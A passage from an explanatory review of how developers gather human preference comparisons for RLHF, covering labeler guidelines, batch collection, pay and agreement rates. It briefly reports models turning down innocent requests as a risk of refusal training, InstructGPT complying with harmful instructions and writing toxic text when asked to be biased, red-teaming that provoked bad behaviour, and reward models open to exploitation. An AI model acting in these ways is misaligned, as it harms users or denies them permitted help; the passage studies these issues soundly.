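Meta also separated helpfulness from safety, with different guidelines for each. In safety comparisons, labelers recorded which answer they preferred and whether each was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of these comparisons, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred answer was safe in 18%. Meta left out comparisons in which a labeler preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed people would find the safer answer better.

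Anthropic's labelers compared answers during a conversation. A labeler typed a request, saw two answers from models with 52 billion parameters, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued from that answer, and the labeler chose again at the next turn. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The researchers chose chat because it was familiar to people and could cover almost any task involving text. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into rules.

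A labeler who wrote the request also knows what it was meant to achieve. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT's labelers, who mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, may have misread what the user wanted. But labelers who write their own prompts may have no real need for the answers, so someone paid to hold conversations all day may ask for different things than a customer with a report to finish would.

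Continuing from the chosen answer had a side effect in Anthropic's data on harm. Labelers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, which is called *red teaming*, and picked the more harmful of the two answers at each turn. This let them push the model as far as possible, but it also made the conversations steadily worse. As a result, the data had many examples of bad behaviour and fewer of a good way to handle a harmful request. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend having labelers choose the better answer even when red teaming.

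### How strong is the preference?

Three of these four collections record how strongly a labeler prefers one answer, but the developers used this information differently. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. Meta kept even the "negligibly better" choices and used preference strength in training its reward models, so that a clearly better answer should get a clearly higher score.

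Using the strengths assumes that labelers mean roughly the same thing by them, and Nvidia's data gives some reason to doubt that. In the three parts labeled through Scale AI, the most common results were near "better" in one direction or the other. In the multilingual part, labeled through Translated, results clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people, deliberately or not, to use the scale differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the two answers were closer in quality. Because the vendors worked on different prompts, the data can't separate these explanations. If the first is right, a developer who gives more weight to strong preferences will give some of it to differences in how the vendors' labelers use the scale, not to differences in quality.

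Ties involve a similar trade-off. If a labeler has to choose between two equally good answers, the choice may be nearly random, and a reward model trained on it partly fits noise. Allowing ties avoids this, but it also lets labelers avoid difficult decisions. OpenAI could encourage ties without losing much data because a ranking with one tie still contains many other pairs. Meta's labelers judged only one pair at a time, so a tie would have produced no preference at all. They had to choose an answer, but could mark it "negligibly better / unsure" to show that the preference might not mean much. Meta offered "about the same" as an option when evaluating finished models, where the aim was to measure the models rather than train them.

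### Editing the better answer

When both answers are poor, a comparison records only which one is less bad. For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta added a step to address this. After choosing, a labeler could edit the better answer, or give the model written feedback and have it produce a new version. Some prompts then had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second, and the rejected one last.

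Editing can add answers to the data that are better than any the current model writes. It also requires some of the writing that comparisons were meant to avoid, though improving a reasonable answer is usually less work than writing one from scratch. Editing is probably most useful on hard prompts, where choosing between two failed answers teaches the model little about what a good one looks like.

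### Why developers keep collecting

A reward model is trained on answers from the models available at the time. An early assistant might often miss the point of a request or stop halfway, so comparisons between its answers will mostly teach the reward model to prefer relevant and complete ones. Training against that reward model then produces an assistant that nearly always writes relevant, complete answers. To improve the assistant further, the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones, but its scores are less reliable for these finer differences because it was trained on few comparisons of that kind.

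For this reason, Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches and trained successively better models as the data came in. Before each new round of tuning, it collected comparisons of answers from the latest models. The 14 batches contained 1,418,091 comparisons in total.

| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per answer | Average tokens per example, with the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
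| 1 | 5,561 | 159 | 547 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 163 | 604 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 | 1,008 |

The batches grew because Meta brought in more labelers and the labelers got faster with practice. As a result, the last three batches contain 45% of all the comparisons, so the later and better models are well represented. The examples also became longer, partly because Meta asked for more conversations with several turns.

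Over the same period, labelers called one answer "significantly better" less and less often, and the share of "negligibly better" or "unsure" choices rose sharply. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the improving models, since it is hard to choose between two answers of equally high quality. That is probably the main cause, though the prompts and the group of labelers were also changing. With fewer clear preferences, each new comparison tended to provide less information than an earlier one, while Meta was paying for far more of them.

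Anthropic collected its comparisons in similar stages. The first set had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm, all on answers from a model not yet trained on human choices. Anthropic trained a reward model on these and used it to choose the answers that labelers saw next, usually from 16 candidates, a method called rejection sampling. This gave 52,000 more comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harm. In the last stage, labelers talked to models trained with RLHF, which Anthropic updated roughly once a week for about five weeks. This stage added 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness.

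Labelers preferred the models trained with the weekly updates to those trained only on the first two sets. More data alone could have produced that result, so Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment that kept the amount of data the same. They say the weekly updates supplied more answers of very high quality, which the earlier sets had too few of. Changes in the pool of labelers complicate the result, because the researchers think the pool's quality probably improved over the project.

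Old comparisons can remain useful. Meta used open collections, including Anthropic's, to train reward models before it had enough data of its own. It later kept them in the training data because it saw no sign that they did harm and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. But old comparisons stop being enough on their own, which is the argument for repeated collection. This applies to HelpSteer3-Preference too, because Nvidia collected its answers from models that were popular in August 2024. A developer training a much stronger model today would want to add comparisons of that model's own answers.

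### What labelers are paid for

Developers seldom publish what they pay per comparison or per demonstration. The way they pay can matter as much as the amount, because someone paid by the task earns more by choosing quickly. Anthropic used Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour. Workers on Mechanical Turk were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data, but Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good conversations with hourly pay.

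Waiting time also affects the cost of a comparison. When Anthropic began generating many candidates for each answer, the replies took longer to appear. Workers told the researchers that this slowed them down, and Anthropic raised their pay. The delay would be worse with a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it replies, unless the developer generates the answers in advance. That is easy with stored prompts like Nvidia's but not in a live conversation.

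### Votes from ordinary users

People also compare answers without being hired to, by voting on them online. The largest open collection that Meta used for Llama 2 had 1,038,480 comparisons from Stack Exchange, and another had 74,882 from Reddit. In collections like these, the answer with more votes counts as the better one. The votes cost the developer nothing, but they don't depend only on quality, because an answer posted early has more time to gather them. People also wrote the answers, so the comparisons don't cover mistakes typical of language models.

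Public arenas collect votes on models' answers. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley helped to start in 2023, a visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad, and the site then reveals the names. Arenas mainly use the votes to rank models, but developers can also train on such data. Chat products sometimes show a user two replies during an ordinary conversation and ask which is better.

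A user who votes is judging an answer to a question they actually had. They know what they meant and can often tell whether the answer helped, while a paid labeler reading a stranger's prompt has to guess at both. Users also bring a far wider range of requests than a few dozen labelers could invent.

However, the developer has little control over how users vote. A paid labeler has guidelines, may have passed a test, and can be required to check facts and give a reason, while a user can vote after reading the first two lines. Users who ask a question because they don't know the answer may not be able to tell which of two confident replies is right. Nvidia could send a programming task to several software engineers and compare their choices, but in a chat product usually only one person judges each pair.

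The developer also doesn't control who votes. Visitors to an arena like trying out models, and the users of a chat product who answer a request for feedback may differ from those who dismiss it. A group could vote repeatedly for one company's model if it learned to recognise that model's style. Training on private conversations also requires permission. Meta trained Llama 2 without any data from the users of its products.

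## What are labelers told to prefer?

Paid labelers follow written guidelines, unlike users who vote online. OpenAI published about a page of its guidelines for InstructGPT, from the final evaluation, in which labelers judged finished models. OpenAI revised its guidelines throughout the project, and the version for collecting training data put the goals in a different order.

### Helpful, truthful and harmless

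OpenAI asked labelers to judge whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave a short definition and some examples for each word.

A *helpful* output follows the user's intention and helps them with their task. It is clear, doesn't ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. It doesn't assume that "football" means American football. It doesn't invent context unless the task calls for it. A polite reply to an invitation shouldn't claim that the user is busy that day, but a model asked to write an email to Socrates can make things up.

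A *truthful* output is accurate and doesn't mislead. A summary should contain only what is in the original text. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should correct the false premise. OpenAI counted "It's not totally clear" as a bad answer because it doesn't correct it.

A *harmless* output doesn't cause physical, psychological, or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment, or institutions that people depend on. OpenAI's examples of what to avoid include abusive language, bad real-world advice, and sexual or violent content that the user didn't ask for.

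Early in the project, labelers marked whether each output was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped this question because it took too much guessing about how customers would use the text. A toxic paragraph does harm in a customer chatbot but could help train a program that detects toxicity. The researchers switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group.

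### When a more helpful answer can win

These goals can conflict. OpenAI told labelers that in most cases they should rank a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. They were to rank the more helpful output higher only if it met all of these conditions:

1. It is much more helpful than the other.
2. It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task doesn't seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

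Suppose a user writes that the basil on their windowsill is turning yellow and asks what to do. Answer A lists possible causes (water, light, nutrients) and suggests asking at a garden centre. Answer B names overwatering as the most likely cause and advises the user to feel the soil, wait until the top is dry before watering again, and check that the pot can drain. Answer B also wrongly states that basil needs at least ten hours of direct sun a day, when the usual advice is six to eight.

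Nothing in A is false, so the general rule favours A, and the labeler then checks whether the exception applies. B is much more helpful because it gives the user a probable cause and something to do about it, while A gives them little they can use. B is only slightly less truthful because its mistake is one number, and a user who believed it would at worst move the pot to a sunnier place. Growing herbs is not a high-stakes domain. B meets all three conditions, so the labeler ranks it higher.

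The labeler still had to decide what counts as "much" and "slightly", since OpenAI set no thresholds. A labeler who knew nothing about basil would not notice the wrong number and would choose B without using the exception, but the data would show the same ranking. Now suppose B also recommended an insecticide without mentioning that the user will probably eat the leaves. The topic is still gardening, but the labeler would have to decide whether this is a slight flaw and whether advice about something people eat counts as high-stakes. OpenAI's list of high-stakes domains ends with "etc.", so the labeler couldn't tell from the list whether this advice qualifies.

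OpenAI told labelers to settle borderline cases by asking themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. Most people would probably still choose B for the yellow leaves. The question is less useful for the insecticide, because the answer depends on whether the labeler noticed the danger.

When two outputs were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, OpenAI told labelers to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the people the task affects in the real world. If the task didn't make clear which one that was, labelers were to mark a tie. They couldn't see where a customer would use an output, so they probably often lacked the information to decide. OpenAI left tied pairs out of the reward model's training data.

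### Helpfulness came first in training

OpenAI told the labelers producing InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. This can lead to a different choice than the final evaluation would. Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child. One answer is to follow the leaflet or ask a pharmacist. The other is a clear schedule of doses, with one dose slightly too high. In the final evaluation, the schedule fails the third condition because this is medical advice, so labelers should prefer the cautious answer. A labeler who was making training data and hadn't realized that the dose was dangerous could reasonably have chosen the schedule.

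Ouyang and colleagues say that the order of priorities in the evaluation reflects what they really cared about. They didn't use it in training because the model would then have had to refuse some requests, which raised design problems they left for later. The right amount of refusing depends on how risky the application is, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

The reward model therefore learned from choices made under one set of priorities, and people judged the finished model under another. As a result, InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps its greatest limitation. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The mismatch over harm probably had little effect on the overall preference results, because only about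 7% of the reward model's training prompts contained sensitive content. Conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness may well have been more common.

OpenAI's guidelines also asked labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict this, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers tended to reward hedging because of the instruction, and that the reward model learned to reward it too. They didn't test this by changing the instruction, and they say the effects of different instructions need more study.

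### More detail, less detail, or one question at a time

In its earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts, OpenAI gave labelers six qualities to consider, roughly in order of importance: whether the summary captures the essence of the post, then clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. It told them there were no hard rules for trading these off, and that they would learn through practice and feedback. New labelers practised on a shared set of comparisons. For some, OpenAI immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why, so they learned the trade-offs partly by copying the researchers' decisions.

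OpenAI also had labelers write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post. This helped them notice ambiguities they could easily miss once they knew the story. When labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 instead of comparing them, OpenAI set a firmer rule about mistakes. A summary containing anything that wasn't in the post could score at most 5 for accuracy.

In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic mostly let labelers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, because it wanted to test training techniques, not define those words. Brief guidance collects a wider range of views but makes each choice harder to interpret. If a labeler prefers a refusal, the developer can't tell whether the labeler thought the request was dangerous or the other answer was badly written.

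Some developers avoid part of the conflict by having labelers judge helpfulness and safety separately. Meta did this for Llama 2, with different guidelines for each. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful in one task and unsafe in the other, so the labeler didn't have to weigh the two. Meta still had to weigh them when it decided how to use both kinds of comparison to train one assistant.

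DeepMind went further with Sparrow, a chatbot it described in 2022. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), it asked labelers whether an answer broke particular rules, such as rules against making threatening statements or offering financial advice. It is easier to judge whether an answer contains financial advice than whether it is harmful. But someone has to write the rules, and an answer can be bad without breaking any of them.

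Guidelines published in 2025 and 2026 include both broad and narrow questions. Nvidia's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference put most weight on what the user mainly wanted, as in the football example. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge other models' answers, people compare two answers separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety, then on overall quality, and explain each choice in two or three sentences. They judge overall quality by which answer would be most helpful and satisfactory for the user, so they still have to weigh the separate qualities themselves.

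*PADMÉ* (2026) has a narrower task, in which people compare two conversations with AI agents on a single named criterion and ignore everything else. A conversation can fail at the user's task and still win on the criterion. People also mark whether they are guessing, leaning one way or certain. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people highlight the passages they liked and disliked in each answer before choosing between them. They are told to use ties "very, very rarely", while OpenAI encouraged ties for InstructGPT. All three guidelines come from research projects, and commercial developers may give their labelers quite different ones.

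### Whose judgement is it?

Asking people which of two answers they like better is different from asking which one better follows a company's rules, even though they respond to both questions by choosing an answer. Coyne distinguishes three roles that a labeler's judgement could play, and argues that developers rarely make clear which one they intend.

- **Extension.** Labelers stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. They should choose what the designers would have chosen.
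- **Evidence.** Labelers provide information about something that doesn't depend on the designers. This can be a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or the views of a community, such as whether people would find a joke offensive.
- **Authority.** Labelers represent the public and have some right to decide how the model should behave. Coyne compares them to a small legislature.

The difference matters most when a designer disagrees with a labeler. Suppose the labeler marks a joke as offensive and the designer sees nothing wrong with it. Under extension, the labeler has made a mistake, and the designer can overrule it. Under evidence, the designer has some reason to think their own judgment is wrong. Under authority, the designer has a reason to accept the labeler's decision while still disagreeing with it.

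Each role also calls for different labelers. A developer that wants labelers to extend its own judgement should look for people who agree with its researchers. For evidence about medicine, it should look for people who know medicine. For evidence about a community's views, it needs a representative sample or people who know those views well. If it gives labelers authority, it needs a random or representative group, and removing people for disagreeing with the researchers would defeat the purpose.

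Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Ouyang and colleagues also preferred labelers whose rankings matched their own. Coyne classifies Anthropic's 2022 work and Sparrow as cases of evidence.

However, InstructGPT's labelers could easily have understood their role in different ways. Coyne points out that someone told to ensure that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless might apply company policy, their own values or community standards. The rest of the published page doesn't make it much clearer which standard to use. The three conditions for preferring a more helpful answer are OpenAI's policy. The question of which output is more likely to harm someone is factual, and the question of which output the labeler would rather receive from a customer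 assistant is, on its face, about the labeler's own preference. If labelers weigh these differently, the reward model learns from a mixture of them.

Coyne suggests that unclear instructions may partly explain why labelers so often disagree, but doesn't test this, and some evidence counts against it. All 19 labelers who responded to OpenAI's InstructGPT survey agreed that the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do. But the survey was small and voluntary, and people can find the same instructions clear and still read them differently. Labelers could also ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room, which would have pushed their choices towards what OpenAI wanted.

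Coyne proposes separating the questions and choosing who should answer each one. The developer can decide on tone, since there is no correct answer and it's the developer's product. People with relevant knowledge should check medical doses, and a representative group should decide whether a model takes a position on a disputed election. This costs more than putting every question to the same labelers. The proposal also leaves open how much each kind of judgement should count when they conflict, as when a friendly tone makes a correct warning less clear. Coyne accepts this and says developers would have to ask who should settle that question too.

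Labelers who are asked which answer they prefer have authority in Coyne's sense only if the group is representative and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors met neither condition, and Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that they, their labelers or their customers were the right people to ask.

### How labelers decide when principles conflict

If a developer gives little guidance, it can still examine the finished comparisons to see what labelers favoured. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* for two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and PKU-SafeRLHF. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, or whether there was no clear difference. The principles came from Collective Constitutional AI, a project on letting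 the public choose a model's principles.

This sorts the pairs into three groups. In a *consensus*, at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other. In a *conflict*, different principles favour different answers, so the labeler has to put one principle above another. In a case of *indifference*, no principle favours either answer, so the principles give no guidance. Between 15% and 20% of pairs were conflicts.

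To find out which principles labelers put first, Buyl and colleagues counted how often labelers sided with each principle when two principles favoured different answers. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflicted in 40 pairs, and the labelers' choice matched "avoid harm" in 30 of them, "avoid harm" would win 75% of those conflicts. The researchers combined these win rates into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest, though no principle won every conflict. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked lowest, which makes sense for data about avoiding harm.

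The wording of the question may affect this ranking. For PKU-SafeRLHF, people recorded which answer was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking from their overall choices was somewhat closer to the helpfulness ranking than to the safety ranking. The gap is within the margin of error, so it is only weak evidence that people asked a general question think first of helpfulness.

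When there was a consensus, labelers also often chose against it, 29% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14% in PKU-SafeRLHF when choosing the better answer overall. It seems too strong to call this arbitrary, as Buyl and colleagues do. Anthropic's labelers had never been given these 21 principles, so a choice against the consensus is a disagreement with GPT-4o about how to apply someone else's list. Buyl and colleagues also acknowledge that judging even one principle, such as rejecting cruelty, takes some discretion. Some of these choices must also be ordinary mistakes.

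Buyl and colleagues then tested whether models learn the labelers' priorities. They trained reward models on each dataset, used these to train two assistant models with RLHF, and had all the models choose between the same pairs of answers. The last column shows how many pairs of principles each model ranked in the opposite order from Anthropic's labelers.

| Who chose, on Anthropic's data | Choices against a consensus | Principles in opposite order |
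|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 29% | – |
| Reward model based on Llama 3 8B | 22% | 14% |
| Reward model based on Mistral 7B | 23% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF | 66%, 67% | 69%, 71% |
| Mistral 7B, before and after RLHF | 8%, 9% | 39%, 44% |
| GPT-4o | under 1% | 35% |

GPT-4o had also applied the principles, so it almost never went against the consensus. The reward models reproduced the labelers' priorities fairly well, but training the assistants on the reward models' scores didn't bring them any closer to those priorities. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to teach assistants how people weigh principles.

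This test may make the assistants look worse than they are. Llama 3 8B went against the consensus about two thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it may have been bad at choosing between two answers in a prompt. RLHF trains a model to write answers, and a model could learn to write what labelers prefer without getting better at choosing. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes the related argument that no test using fixed pairs can show how often a model refuses a request, asks what the user meant or gives a cautious partial answer. These are also ways of applying principles, and a developer can measure them only by looking at answers the model writes itself.

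## Who does the comparing, and how often do they agree?

A reward model learns both its labelers' priorities and the developer's, so developers hire labelers with some care. OpenAI tested candidates for the InstructGPT labeling work in four ways.

1. Candidates flagged sensitive prompts and answers, meaning any that could stir strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text. OpenAI compared their flags with its researchers' flags.
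2. Candidates ranked several answers to customers' prompts, and OpenAI compared these rankings with its researchers' rankings.
3. Candidates took the writing test on sensitive prompts.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings, and a score of about 6 out of 7 for the writing. These were soft cutoffs, and OpenAI used its judgement to make the final selection. Ouyang and colleagues added the fourth question because they wanted a team that could recognise sensitive text about many different groups, and they could not legally hire by demographic group.

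The first two tests favoured people who already agreed with the researchers, which fits Coyne's view of InstructGPT as a case of extension.

Nineteen labelers answered OpenAI's survey about themselves. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%), although more than 96% of the text they worked on was in English. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair and two were neutral, while about a third found the work repetitive. The survey covered people who had chosen to do the work, so the results are probably somewhat too positive.

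### Checking labelers during the work

OpenAI supervised labelers more closely in its earlier summarization project. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers went through paid training, and OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid them by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. The researchers held office hours and video calls to discuss disagreements, and fired the lowest performers.

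Labelers' standards can also drift over months of work. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons between summaries by the same SFT model and human-written ones in most batches, and tracked how often labelers preferred each. These rates stayed roughly constant.

An older way to check labelers is to give them questions with known answers. In the experiments described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI mixed such questions in with the real ones and used the results to estimate how reliable each labeler was.

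It's less clear that removing weak labelers improves the final model. When the summarization researchers left out workers with lower agreement rates, their reward model did not become more accurate. The model learned less from choices that labelers made with low confidence than from confident ones, but including them still helped. This fits the decision by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic to collect a large dataset with little checking, though they did restrict who could take part. They recruited US workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification after spot checks suggested that the site's general and international workers produced considerably worse data.

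### Vendors and specialists

Most developers now buy comparisons from vendors, which recruit and manage the labelers. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The developer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. They use the early batches to correct misunderstandings, and the developer expects to throw out more of that data than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new comparisons should be visibly improving the model.

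Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000. Developers have to book specialists in maths or programming weeks ahead, and if the model isn't ready when the specialists start, developers may have to collect comparisons of answers they have little confidence in. He reports that some vendors delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model.

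Lambert estimates that a single human comparison cost a developer $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes more than $10. That price also covers recruitment, management and checking, so we can't infer the labeler's pay from it. Published wages come mainly from academic studies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, paid people on the crowdwork site Prolific $14 an hour. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paid participants in line with Malaysia's minimum wage. Neither figure is a good guide to what a commercial vendor pays a software engineer or a doctor.

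### How often two people choose the same answer

The agreement rates in this table come from projects between 2020 and 2022.

| Whose choices | What they compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labelers, with each other | Answers to varied prompts | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| InstructGPT's held-out labelers, with each other | Answers to varied prompts | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| OpenAI's summarization labelers, with each other | Summaries in the training data | 72% |
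| The same labelers, with researchers | Summaries by one SFT model | 77 ± 2% |
| OpenAI's summarization researchers, with each other | Summaries by the same SFT model | 73 ± 4% |
| Anthropic's labelers, with researchers | Answers in conversations | About 63% |

The held-out labelers supplied no training data and did not take the screening test, yet they agreed with each other more often than the labelers who had passed it. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why. The result is no evidence that screening raised agreement, though screening may still have helped, since the held-out group may have judged easier pairs.

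In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so the researchers were not much more consistent than the labelers.

Bai and colleagues called their agreement figure poor. It comes from about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were unusually hard, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on them. Anthropic had also let labelers decide what "helpful" meant, which left them more room to disagree with the researchers.

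Agreement depends heavily on which pairs people judge. The summarization researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same RLHF model, and about 80% when one came from an SFT model and the other from a person. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can help people notice something they missed, but it can also lead them to defer to a confident colleague.

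Agreement rates also depend on how many answers are compared. In the 2019 experiments, labelers picked the best of several answers, so guessing would have led them to agree with researchers a third of the time or less. They agreed 38 ± 5% of the time on summaries and 44 ± 5% on a task about the sentiment of a text.

### What 72.6% implies about one labeler

Suppose that for every pair of answers, each labeler independently picks the majority's choice with the same probability *p*. Two labelers agree if both pick the majority's choice or both pick the other answer, so

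$$\text{agreement rate} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Solving *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.726 gives *p* ≈ 0.836, so under these assumptions each labeler sides with the majority about 84% of the time. Two labelers disagree more often than either one departs from the majority, because they disagree whenever exactly one of them departs from it.

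In real comparisons, *p* varies from pair to pair. If 45% of pairs are so clear that everyone agrees, and people split evenly on the other 55%, two labelers will agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the rest, which again gives about 73%. All the disagreement then comes from pairs with no majority preference, rather than from mistakes on clear ones.

Asking three labelers and taking the majority vote removes many of the errors if each labeler errs independently 16% of the time. But if all the disagreement comes from pairs of answers on which people are evenly split, the result of the vote is still random.

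In the summarization project, on pairs that enough people had judged, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. If *p* were the same for everyone on every pair, including the researchers, the rate should rise from 72% to about 78%. If all the disagreement came from evenly split pairs, it shouldn't rise at all. The result is much closer to the first case, which suggests that a good deal of the disagreement was individual error or idiosyncrasy. But the researchers give no margin of error for the gain, and summaries leave less room for taste than many other requests. OpenAI still usually collected only one choice per pair, to cover more pairs.

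The calculation also assumes that labelers make their mistakes independently. If an answer contains a convincing false claim, both labelers may miss it and prefer the worse answer. The 84% is therefore an estimate of how often a labeler agrees with other labelers, and it could be well above the rate at which labelers choose the better answer.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether groups of InstructGPT labelers had different tastes. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the four training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that most of what a reward model learned from some labelers carried over to others, at least among people OpenAI had selected by the same test.

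### Asking the same person again

If people disagree because they have different tastes, each person should make the same choice when they judge the same answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of this. Participants asked questions from their own ChatGPT history and compared two answers from the same model, one given with facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

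| First choice | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People changed their judgement on nearly a third of the pairs. If each participant had a usual choice for each pair and made it independently with the same probability each time, repeating their judgement on 68% of pairs would mean they made their usual choice 80% of the time.

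With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could answer "about the same", so some changes may have been from a preference to a tie. The researchers had also picked pairs in which the facts about the user substantially changed the answer. People may waver more over how much an assistant should bring up their job or hobbies than over whether an answer is correct.

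Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every disagreement between labelers as a difference in values. If one person can't reliably make the same choice twice, two people with the same values will disagree fairly often.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied why labelers disagree by examining individual choices in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five people rated each answer for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues counted the answer a person rated higher as that person's choice.

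A pair counts as *diverging* if people preferred different answers and at least one person had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. People had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded what seemed to have caused each disagreement. A pair could have more than one cause. The table lists the main causes.

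| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other gave a general reply in 53. A reader could reasonably prefer the longer answer for help deciding or the shorter one for a quick opinion. Another prompt said to pretend to be a database server. One model described itself as a reliable server and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are fair readings of the request.

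Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from labeler error. The examples support this up to a point, but the researchers inferred other people's reasons from the finished answers, and when three of them classified the same pairs, they agreed only moderately. A labeler can also seem to have chosen an answer for its length when they were simply tired and careless. The retest result suggests that some people would choose the other necklace answer a few days later, so labels can be noisy even when a pair allows for real differences in taste.

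How a developer handles disagreement affects how much of it outsiders can see. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, calculated after Nvidia removed the outlying choices and the most contested pairs. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the previous collection, Nvidia reports 0.878 after similar filtering. Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.389 from the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings and 0.268 for MultiPref. The two HelpSteer2 figures use different kinds of judgement, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, but readers can infer little from the high figures about how often Nvidia's labelers agreed before filtering.

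A developer can also use the disagreement. Usually, a reward model learns from the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues found that such models favour one answer about as strongly when people disagree as when they agree. An assistant trained on those scores learns to satisfy one side, because the scores don't show that people disagreed. Training the reward model on every individual choice did not fix this, but a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at identifying contested pairs. A developer might use that information to have the assistant ask what the user meant, for example.

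### When people have no settled preference

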